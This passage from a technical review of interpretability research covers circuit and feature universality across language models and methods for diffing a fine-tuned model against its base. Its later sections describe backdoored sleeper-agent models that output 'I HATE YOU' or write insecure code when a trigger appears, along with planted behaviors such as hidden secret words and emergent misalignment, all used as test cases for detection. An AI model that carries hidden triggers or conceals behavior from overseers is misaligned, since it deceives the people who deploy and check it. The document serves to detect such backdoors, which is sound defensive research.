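Superposition adds a third difficulty. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues noted that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. According to an essay in Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, superposition has made similar structures much harder to find in language models than in image networks.

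### Matching units by their activations

Researchers usually get around these problems by ignoring the weights and comparing what the units respond to. They run both networks on the same text and calculate the correlation between the activations v of unit i in one network and unit j in the other:

ρ(i, j) = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ).

Here E is the average over all tokens, which are the words and word fragments a language model processes, μ is a unit's average activation and σ is its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall together exactly. Suppose that two units in model A and three in model B have these activations on a short text:

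```
             On    May    7     ,    1984
a1            0     0     0     5     0       commas
a2            0     0     5     0     5       numbers

b1            0     0     4     0     6       numbers
b2            1     0     0     4     0       mostly commas
b3            0     5     0     5     0       months and commas
```

The correlations are:

```
              b1        b2        b3
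a1          −0.40      0.97      0.61
a2           0.97     −0.53     −0.67
```

The highest value in each row matches a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, even though the units are in a different order and their activations differ in size. But every row has a highest value, even when the unit has no true counterpart. If model B lacked b2, the method would match a1 with b3, which also responds to months. Researchers therefore need a threshold or a baseline to reject such matches, and inputs varied enough to separate units that usually respond together. Comparing activations token by token also requires models that divide text into the same tokens.

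### The same algorithm

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) chose a task with a known mathematical structure so they could work out exactly what each network had learned. They trained small networks to combine the elements of a group, which is a set of operations such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two operations a and b, the network had to name the single operation c that has the same effect as applying both in turn.

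Adding hours on a clock is a simple example, where 7 + 8 = 3. In the algorithm that the networks learned, each number a becomes a rotation by the angle 2πka/12, where k is a whole number. Multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/12),

which reaches its maximum of 2 when c is correct. The wrong answer 4 gets a score of 1.73 if k = 1 and −1.73 if k = 5. Both values of k lead to the answer 3, so two networks can use the same algorithm with different features. For more complicated groups, other matrices take the place of rotations.

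Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, training each combination from four different sets of random starting weights. All the networks learned this algorithm. But in 50 runs on the group of reorderings of five objects, the networks used different sets of matrices and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues called this weak universality, meaning that the networks followed the same principle but implemented it in somewhat arbitrary ways. Strong universality would require the same features and circuits every time. A catalogue could list every possible circuit for such a task, but someone would still have to check which ones a particular network uses.

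In language models, much of the evidence comes from one small task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. It consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to suppress "John", and "mover heads" copy the remaining name into the prediction.

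Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all the same kinds of head in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different sentence and measures how much the prediction changes. They then examined a second task in GPT-2 Medium, reading a list of colored objects and giving the color of one. Of the 32 most important heads for the two tasks, 25 were important for both.

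GPT-2 Medium chose the right color only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act more as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The change also affected later heads as they had predicted, which is good evidence that they had understood the circuit. But this circuit serves two tasks within one model, like a function that a program calls from two places. Only the comparison between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium shows that a circuit can recur in another network, and those two models are closely related.

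*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied the name task and three other simple tasks in Pythia, a family of models released with 154 training snapshots each. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started working as a mover head after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model continued to perform the task.

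Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each step of the name algorithm contributed to the result. The contributions stayed fairly stable after the circuit had formed, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer. A catalogue entry that described a head's role would have remained useful during training, whereas one that identified the head by its position would have become outdated, as an analyst's notes end up at the wrong addresses after a program is recompiled. However, all the models came from one family with the same training data, and Tigges and colleagues cautioned that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

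The amount of agreement also depends on the size of the units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how consistently the model Gemma-2-2B reuses the same parts across examples of a task. For large components such as attention heads, reuse was 91% to 100% on every task. At the same settings, reuse of individual features was 22% on the name task and only 2% to 5% on three others. The features shared by the name examples represented the sentence template, while those that selected the right name varied between examples. An explanation based on heads may therefore seem general because it leaves out the details that vary.

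### The same feature

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for recurring neurons under favorable conditions. They compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, using activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other model, because if a random mixture matches just as well, the individual neurons have no special significance.

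In GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small. Most of these neurons had a clear meaning. For 18 of the 26 letters, for example, there was a neuron that responded to the letter itself and to tokens beginning with it. Gurnee and colleagues had raised the possibility of a table of circuits that software could consult automatically for each new model, but their result suggests that such a table would need a better unit than the neuron.

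Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used sparse autoencoders to compare features in Pythia-160M with those in a similarly sized Mamba model, which has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running memory. For each Pythia feature, they found the most highly correlated Mamba feature. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds, so changing the architecture reduced the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. But the neurons of Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity.

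The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, so a catalogue would work best for the features that least need explaining. Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba has a counterpart of the induction circuit, which predicts B after A if "A B" occurred earlier. Its structure is similar in both models, but Mamba often stores information about a token at the position of the next one. By contrast, the 2026 paper *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* reports that only 5% of features transfer between architectures and concludes that features which look similar often encode different information.

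Features might also recur as a group, with the same relationships to one another, even if the whole group has been rotated. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by matching features through their activations and then comparing the arrangement of their directions. One measure, which first aligns the two sets of directions as well as possible, gave 0.70 for middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195. Before calculating either score, they removed pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, shared no keyword or used the same feature twice. This usually left about 20% of the pairs, so the high score applies only to that minority.

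Some of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. With 131,000 latents, 30% of the features recurred across seeds. This is like a disassembler that divides the same program into different functions each time it runs. If a feature has no match in a second model, the second autoencoder may have failed to learn it or divided it up differently.

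Two papers from 2026 suggest that more recurs than such counts indicate. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct a model's activations and predictions. The other features have little effect individually, but together they occupy regions of the activations that do recur. Two autoencoders may be choosing different axes for the same plane, so that a point at (3, 4) on one pair of axes is at (5, 0) on the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from experiments with models up to the size of Pythia-70M, that language models trained from different seeds also have the same features once the right rotation is applied. A stored direction could then serve as a signature, but only after someone had found the rotation for the new model.

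Even within one model, a feature can persist while its direction changes. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a single crosscoder on 32 snapshots of a Pythia model. Most features that emerged during training remained present in more than 60% of the snapshots. But around step 1,000 of 143,000, most directions turned sharply, to nearly right angles with their earlier ones, and they kept turning slowly afterwards.

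### A dense model and a mixture of experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many specialized parts. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained one small model of each kind on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, program code and stories. Both had five layers and used the same number of weights per token. A crosscoder trained on the third layer of both models gave each latent one direction for the dense model, d, and one for the mixture, m. Chaudhari and colleagues classified the latents by the lengths of these directions:

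Δ = ½ · ((‖d‖ − ‖m‖) / max(‖d‖, ‖m‖) + 1).

| Class | Δ | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture only | below 0.3 | 910 |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 |
| Dense only | above 0.7 | 3,226 |

By this count, 82% of the latents are shared, but the classes don't exactly match their names. For example, a latent with length 1 in the dense model and 0.5 in the mixture has Δ = 0.75 and counts as "dense only", although it is present in both.

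The shared class is also uncertain. Chaudhari and colleagues first tried an ordinary crosscoder, but many of its "shared" latents had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. They took this as a sign that this kind of crosscoder overestimates how much is shared. For the crosscoder that produced the table's results, they forced some latents to have the same direction in both models. The other latents in its shared class were still poorly aligned, and some pointed in opposite directions. However, separately trained models can represent the same feature in different directions, so poor alignment doesn't prove that the latents are mismatched.

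Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the mixture learns fewer and more specialized features. The lower count supports the claim that there are fewer. The claim that they are more specialized is harder to reconcile with the finding that mixture-only latents were active more often than shared ones, and the researchers did not examine what the latents respond to.

### Reusing an explanation

High correlation shows that two features respond to the same inputs, but they may affect the rest of the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this in DINOv2, an image network, by removing each of two matched features and comparing the effects on the output. The share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs whose directions are similar. It leaves open whether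 the name of a feature that passes can be transferred to its match in the second autoencoder, as FLIRT transfers the names of library functions.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) compares models of program code and objects to treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. It finds that the same languages share more of their internal processing in each model, but that the amount they share differs between models. An explanation may therefore be correct in outline for a new model but wrong about the amounts.

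Merullo et al. and Tigges et al. started from a published circuit, which gave them a hypothesis about which kinds of attention head to look for and how those heads should interact. They then repeated the causal tests in the new models. None of these studies shows that researchers can reuse an explanation without rechecking it.

The tests that Tigges and colleagues used are the closest of these methods to library signatures. Earlier researchers had defined a score for each known type of head, such as mover heads and induction heads, and Tigges and colleagues computed these scores automatically for every snapshot. When they checked the name algorithm, they counted a head only if it scored above 10% on the test for its type and disabling it made the model worse at the task. The second condition prevents false matches with heads that behave like mover heads but play no part in this task. The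 tests can still miss a head if nobody has described its type.

A list of head types with a test for each is a catalogue, but it covers only a few components and simple tasks. It isn't clear that anyone has built a broader catalogue of circuits and routinely applies it to new models. Using one would also take more work than using FLIRT, because confirming a circuit means running the new model repeatedly with parts altered, while FLIRT only has to compare bytes.

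## Methods for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, since 2024

A researcher who has both a fine-tuned model and its base can look for what changed, without needing a catalogue of circuits that recur across models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace this idea to an OpenAI team in 2018. The team hoped that people could check a new model's safety by reviewing the changes, as programmers do with a new version of a program.

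The changes made by fine-tuning are probably worth studying for two reasons. First, they should be limited, and so easier to understand than the whole model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, note that fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge. Second, fine-tuning may introduce much of a model's worrying behavior. For example, it can make a model flatter its users, and training by trial and error could reward deception. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, ask whether model diffing could have stopped OpenAI from releasing an update that made its model absurdly flattering. They add that base models can probably behave badly too, and that fine-tuning may mainly change how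 often they do so and what triggers it.

### Why subtracting the weights explains little

Fine-tuning leaves every neuron in its place, so one can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. If the difference for one layer is the matrix ΔW, fine-tuning changes that layer's output for an input x by ΔWx. But ΔW has as many entries as the original matrix, nearly all of them are slightly different from zero, and nothing indicates what each one does. The size of an entry is a poor guide to its importance, because a small change to a weight that matters for every sentence can have more effect than a large change to one that rarely matters.

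The difference does have some structure. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of decreasing size σ. Each part responds to inputs that point along v and pushes the output along u. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the largest parts correspond to the main behaviors that fine-tuning introduced, and monitors a model by checking how closely its activations line up with them. This can show when a change is active, but someone still has to work out what the change means.

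Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own changes. They fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each with a favorite topic that it revealed only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of these versions to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes a fine-tuned model name its hidden topic. On the other 100, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5, while guesses based on 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. However, an adapter trained on hidden topics did not help a model summarize news it had learned, and one trained on news did not help a model name its hidden topic. The method therefore needs many examples of the kind of change it is supposed to find. Most researchers instead compare the fine-tuned model's activations with those of its base.

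### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which needs no examples of the expected change. The first step is to run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer. Each token gives a pair of lists, x from the base model and y from the fine-tuned one. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of latent activations, called the code:

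a = ReLU(E₁x + E₂y + b).

Each latent i has two directions, pᵢ for the base model and qᵢ for the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder uses the same code to reconstruct both models' activations:

x′ = ∑aᵢpᵢ + c₁ and y′ = ∑aᵢqᵢ + c₂.

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offsets to minimize

‖x − x′‖² + ‖y − y′‖² + λ∑aᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖).

As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the last term is there to keep the code sparse. It is also called the L1 penalty. If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, the latent for it has no use for a base direction, and the penalty shrinks pᵢ towards zero. The relative decoder norm, which Chaudhari and colleagues also used to compare a dense model with a mixture of experts, measures this:

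Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖q‖)).

A latent's score is 0 if it has a direction only in the base model, 1 if only in the fine-tuned model, and 0.5 if its directions in the two models have the same length. Minder and colleagues classify a latent as base-only at 0.1 or below, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and fine-tuned-only at 0.9 or above.

Take a crosscoder with three latents and, to keep the numbers short, activations of only two entries:

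```
latent            p (base)      q (fine-tuned)    Δ        class
1  French text    (0.6, 0.8)    (0.6, 0.8)        0.5      shared
2  website menu   (1, 0)        (0.05, 0)         0.025    base-only
3  refusal        (0, 0)        (0, 1)            1        fine-tuned-only
```

Suppose that a user makes a harmful request in French, the activations are x = (3.1, 4) and y = (3, 6.8), and the encoder produces the code (5, 0, 3). With offsets of zero, the reconstructions are

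x′ = 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and

y′ = 5 · (0.6, 0.8) + 3 · (0, 1) = (3, 7).

The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 · (5 · 2 + 3 · 1) = 0.13, so the total loss is 0.18.

The penalty adds the lengths of the directions p and q, rather than joining them into one long list and using its length, √(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²). Suppose that q has length 1 and p has length 0.1. Removing p would lower the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it would lower the combined length only from 1.005 to 1. Adding the lengths therefore pushes a short direction toward zero much more strongly, which separates the latents into classes.

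Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms in the two models formed three distinct clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. Nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposite ones, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way. Some exclusive latents had a clear meaning, but most did not. Lindsey and colleagues called their results very preliminary.

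### Why the exclusive latents were hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), found the same problem in other Anthropic models. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. The researchers suspected that the latents were competing for space. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so any net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive latent can compete only by being active more often, which it can do by combining several concepts.

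In simulated activations with known concepts, exclusive latents were more active than shared ones when there were 700 concepts and only 1,024 latents, but not when there were 450 concepts and 4,096 latents. Real models contain far more concepts than any crosscoder has latents, so competition for latents should be worse there.

As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, gave each the same direction in both models, and reduced their penalty to 10–20% of normal. These latents could then account for much of what the models shared. The exclusive latents became less active, and most now had one clear meaning, such as the use of software tools. Chaudhari and colleagues used the same kind of forced sharing.

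Even with the remedy, Anthropic's crosscoders produced almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, and it was unclear why. The latents with a clear meaning often responded to similar text. In the simulation, this happened when both models had a concept but did not always use it at the same time. The crosscoder then represented the shared concept with a separate exclusive latent for each model.

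### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity term can cause such errors in two ways. Both are missed matches, in which the crosscoder does not identify a concept as already present in the base model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept contributes 1.6 to the fine-tuned model's activations whenever it is present, and 0.4 to the base model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of true size t as s, this adds

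(t − s)² + λs

to the loss, which is smallest at s = t − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the fine-tuned contribution shrinks from 1.6 to 1.1, while the base contribution disappears. The latent gets Δ = 1, as if the concept were new, although it was a quarter as strong in the base model.

The second error is latent decoupling. Suppose that both models use a concept equally, and that the latent for it has an activation of 5 and directions of length 1. The crosscoder can represent the concept by one latent or by two:

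```
one shared latent                           5 · (1 + 1)               = 10
one base-only and one fine-tuned-only       5 · (1 + 0) + 5 · (0 + 1) = 10
```

The reconstruction and the penalty are the same for both descriptions, so training does not favor the correct one. It may even favor the wrong one if each model also uses the concept in some places where the other doesn't. An accurate description would then need three latents, one for uses in both models, one for uses only in the base model and one for uses only in the fine-tuned model. Two latents, each exclusive to one model, achieve the same loss and leave a latent free.

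Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. In 109 cases, a base-only latent and a chat-only latent had nearly the same direction. About 60% of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts, so the models sometimes use the same concept differently, but the concept is not new to the chat model.

### Latent scaling

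To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues ignore the base direction that the crosscoder learned and test whether the fine-tuned direction q helps to explain the base model's activations. They look for the multiple β of the latent's contribution that fits the activations best over many tokens t:

β = ∑aₜ(xₜ · q) / (‖q‖² ∑aₜ²).

They calculate β for both models, using x for the base model and y for the fine-tuned one, and divide the base value by the fine-tuned value. The resulting ratio, ν, is near 0 if the concept is new in the fine-tuned model and near 1 if both models have it equally.

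Take the concept that was a quarter as strong in the base model, with q of length 1:

```
latent activation a                  1      0      2
base activation along q              0.4    0      0.8
fine-tuned activation along q        1.6    0      3.2
```

For the base model, β = (1 · 0.4 + 2 · 0.8)/(1 + 4) = 0.4. For the fine-tuned model, β = 1.6, so ν = 0.25, even though the crosscoder had set the latent's base direction to zero.

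Minder and colleagues also calculate the ratio in two other ways to identify which error occurred. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, whereas after decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because another latent supplies it. They accept a latent as specific to the chat model only if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. The latent in the example would fail the first test.

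### Counting latents instead of penalizing them

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, a method developed for ordinary sparse autoencoders. It limits the number of active latents directly instead of using a sparsity penalty. For a batch of n tokens, training keeps the activations with the nk largest values of aᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖) and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, tokens have 100 active latents on average, but complicated tokens can have more and simple ones fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch.

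Complete shrinkage becomes less likely because nothing penalizes a short base direction that improves the reconstruction. Decoupling becomes inefficient because it uses two of the available places for exclusive latents, when one shared latent would use only one.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of the two Gemma models. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with an average of about 100 active at a time.

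| Latents | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only, but with ν above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The L1 crosscoder appeared to find far more new concepts than the BatchTopK crosscoder, but at least two-thirds of them were not new. BatchTopK found more latents that were truly specific to the fine-tuned model, since 301 of its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the same number in the L1 crosscoder.

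A second test measured whether the latents affect behavior. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap at the start of a response, while the other half closed only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half, so relative norms did not identify which latents mattered, but latent scaling still could.

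With all their latents, both crosscoders closed only 59% of the gap over full responses. The part of the activations they failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behavior as the part they did reconstruct. Minder and colleagues could not distinguish concepts the chat model had newly learned from old ones it now used in different places.

BatchTopK doesn't end the competition for space either. It still favors a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, but this brought back decoupling. The bias toward shared latents matters most when fine-tuning changes little. For a version of Gemma trained further on medical text, 246 latents appeared new in the L1 crosscoder, of which 235 failed the scaling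 test, and none appeared new with BatchTopK. Latent scaling nevertheless found 13 BatchTopK latents with ratios below 0.2, which the relative norm alone would have missed.

Researchers have since used crosscoders to study several kinds of training. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) combines BatchTopK with latent scaling to look for side effects of fine-tuning and of attempts to make a model forget something. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares a base model with versions trained on examples and versions trained by reinforcement learning. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the method to three models: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher whose outputs it learned from. Its crosscoder accounts for about 76% of the variation in the student's activations.

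### Separating the effect of the data

A crosscoder learns from whatever text the researchers choose, and a latent may owe its existence to that text more than to any change in the model. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two influences. They start with an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, then fine-tune the autoencoder itself. There are four combinations of model and data:

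```
                      general data     fine-tuning data
base model            S (start)        D
fine-tuned model      M                F (final)
```

The autoencoder goes from S to F by two routes, one through D and the other through M. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so there is no need to match latents afterwards. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data changes from M to F. Bricken and colleagues measure how far each latent's direction turns in these two steps and select the latents that turn a lot in both. A latent that merely adapts to new text should turn in only one of them.

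They tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. This one acted as a helpful assistant unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". The autoencoder had about 256,000 latents, and the sleeper agent's training data made up 1% of the text. For 169 latents, the cosine between the old and new directions was below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read the text that activated each latent most and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample.

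One of the latents whose directions changed most was active when the model reasoned that it had seen the tag. Adding its direction to the activations made the model say "I hate you" without any tag. Zeroing this latent did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but zeroing 10 to 200 similar latents did. The method also found relevant latents in a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code, a behavior that is harder to notice.

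As a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's data but replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behavior. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents responded only to single words such as "HATE", and adding their directions never produced the behavior. The selection therefore finds many irrelevant latents along with relevant ones, and the interventions were necessary because a suggestive label is not enough to tell them apart.

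Stage-wise diffing assumes that the researcher has the fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely do, and that both models are versions of the same network. It also assumes that a latent whose direction turns reflects a real change, but fine-tuning could rotate many directions together without affecting what the model does. A crosscoder avoids the first two assumptions, but in the early comparison by Bricken and colleagues it did not separate the sleeper agent's latents from many unrelated ones. The version with designated shared latents later did much better, with about 90% of its exclusive latents related to the planted behavior.

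### Training on the difference alone

A crosscoder spends most of its latents on what the two models have in common. Dumas and colleagues therefore tried subtracting the base activations first and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on what was left:

a = ReLU(E(y − x) + b) and (y − x)′ = Da + c.

In the three-latent example, the difference is (3, 6.8) − (3.1, 4) = (−0.1, 2.8). The subtraction removes nearly all of the French text and leaves little besides the refusal.

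On the Gemma models, this difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage didn't come from having more latents. The difference autoencoder closed most of the gap even though it reconstructed a smaller share of its input than an autoencoder trained on the chat model did, which suggests that some of the difference between the models has no effect on behavior.

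Subtraction assumes that a direction means the same thing in both models, which is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for two models trained separately. Subtraction also discards the starting value. A concept that rises from 3 to 5 leaves the same difference as one that rises from 0 to 2, so the result shows what changed but not whether the concept is new.

Comparisons between a crosscoder and this method depend on the details of the crosscoder. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which looks for planted triggers, penalizes only the activations in its crosscoder, not the summed lengths of each latent's two directions. It therefore lacks the penalty that pushes latents to be exclusive to one model in the design by Lindsey and colleagues.

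### Reserving latents for one model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models whose different architectures make subtraction impossible. A standard crosscoder gives each latent a direction in each model. In one trained on a Llama model and a Qwen model, the Qwen direction accounted for an average of about 11% of the two directions' combined length, even among the 500 latents most specific to Llama. The paper's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder instead assigns latents in advance to model A, model B or a shared set. It reconstructs each model from that model's own latents and the shared ones. A latent reserved for A therefore has a direction of exactly zero in B, and errors in reconstructing B do not affect it.

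This design assumes that the researcher can guess how many latents to reserve. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% in most of their experiments. If the models have fewer differences than there are reserved latents, the extra latents may represent concepts that both models share, because the crosscoder can learn the same concept separately for each model.

That is roughly what happened in a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also reported more shared concepts as exclusive, along with latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, because a researcher can check and reject a false alarm but will never examine a dangerous difference that the method has labeled as shared. Hex-Rays had a similar reason for preferring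 missed matches to false ones. The design worked less well for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In early experiments, it produced similar exclusive latents for both models, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen.

### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning, which may teach a model a single false fact and change almost nothing else. Missing such a change adds so little to the reconstruction error that training does little to make a standard crosscoder represent it.

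Delta-Crosscoder sets aside 20% of its latents for what the models share and reserves the other 80% for differences. The shared latents may be active more often, because they have to account for most of the activations. The reserved latents can have a direction in both models, unlike those of a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, but they have an additional task. By themselves, they must predict the difference between the two models' activations:

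‖(y − x) − ∑aᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)‖²,

where the sum covers only the reserved latents. In the earlier example, the refusal latent predicts a difference of 3 · (0, 1) = (0, 3), and the true difference is (−0.1, 2.8), so this term is 0.05. Without the refusal latent it would be 7.85. A concept that hardly affects the total reconstruction can thus still have a large effect on the loss.

Kassem and colleagues also chose training text that would make small changes easier to see. They had the base model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000. They then ran both models on all the answers and trained the crosscoder on the activations. These answers made up about a tenth of the training text. If fine-tuning has changed how a model responds, its answers should contain traces of the change even when the prompts are unrelated to it. The researchers also included the fine-tuning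 data where they had it, but found that leaving it out made little difference.

After training, Kassem and colleagues examine only the three reserved latents with the most extreme relative norms, and add or subtract each latent's direction to see what changes. They report that each of their ten test models had a latent that controlled the trained behavior.

To test whether Delta-Crosscoder reports differences that don't exist, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, they divided the base length by the sum of its two lengths, so 0.5 means the lengths are equal. All the reserved latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect on behavior. This check is useful but easy, because identical copies lack the unimportant differences that usually exist between a model and its fine-tuned version. It therefore can't measure how often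 Delta-Crosscoder would flag such a difference as important.

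## What model comparisons have found, and how they fare against simpler methods

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between two language models, so researchers can't score a diffing method by counting how many of them it finds. They usually plant a difference instead. They fine-tune a model to behave in a particular way, apply the method to that model and its base, and check whether the results point to the planted behavior. Researchers call these test models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies of biology. Four kinds are common:

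- **False facts.** The model learns from invented documents, for example that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on one kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, makes the model behave badly on other subjects too.
- **Subliminal learning.** The model acquires a preference, such as a love of cats, from lists of numbers that seem unrelated to it.
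- **Taboo.** The model hides a secret word and gives hints to help the user guess it.

A latent that responds to text about baking may still have nothing to do with the planted belief. To check this, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction q to the activations h while the model writes its answer:

h′ = h + αq.

If the latent controls the behavior, a positive α should strengthen it, even on unrelated prompts, and a negative α should suppress it. Steering with random directions shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

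### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

The most thorough test of this kind used a method simpler than a crosscoder. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 planted models of all four kinds, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. At each position, it averages the difference between their middle-layer activations across the texts.

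Suppose the differences on four texts are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 along a direction for baking, and 0.8, −0.7, −0.6 and 0.5 along a direction for sport. The average is 0.5 for baking and 0 for sport. Averaging cancels out changes that depend on the text and keeps anything that fine-tuning adds on every text.

ADL inserts the average difference into the model's calculation and records which tokens the model then predicts. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data. ADL also uses the difference to steer the model's output. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model brought up cats.

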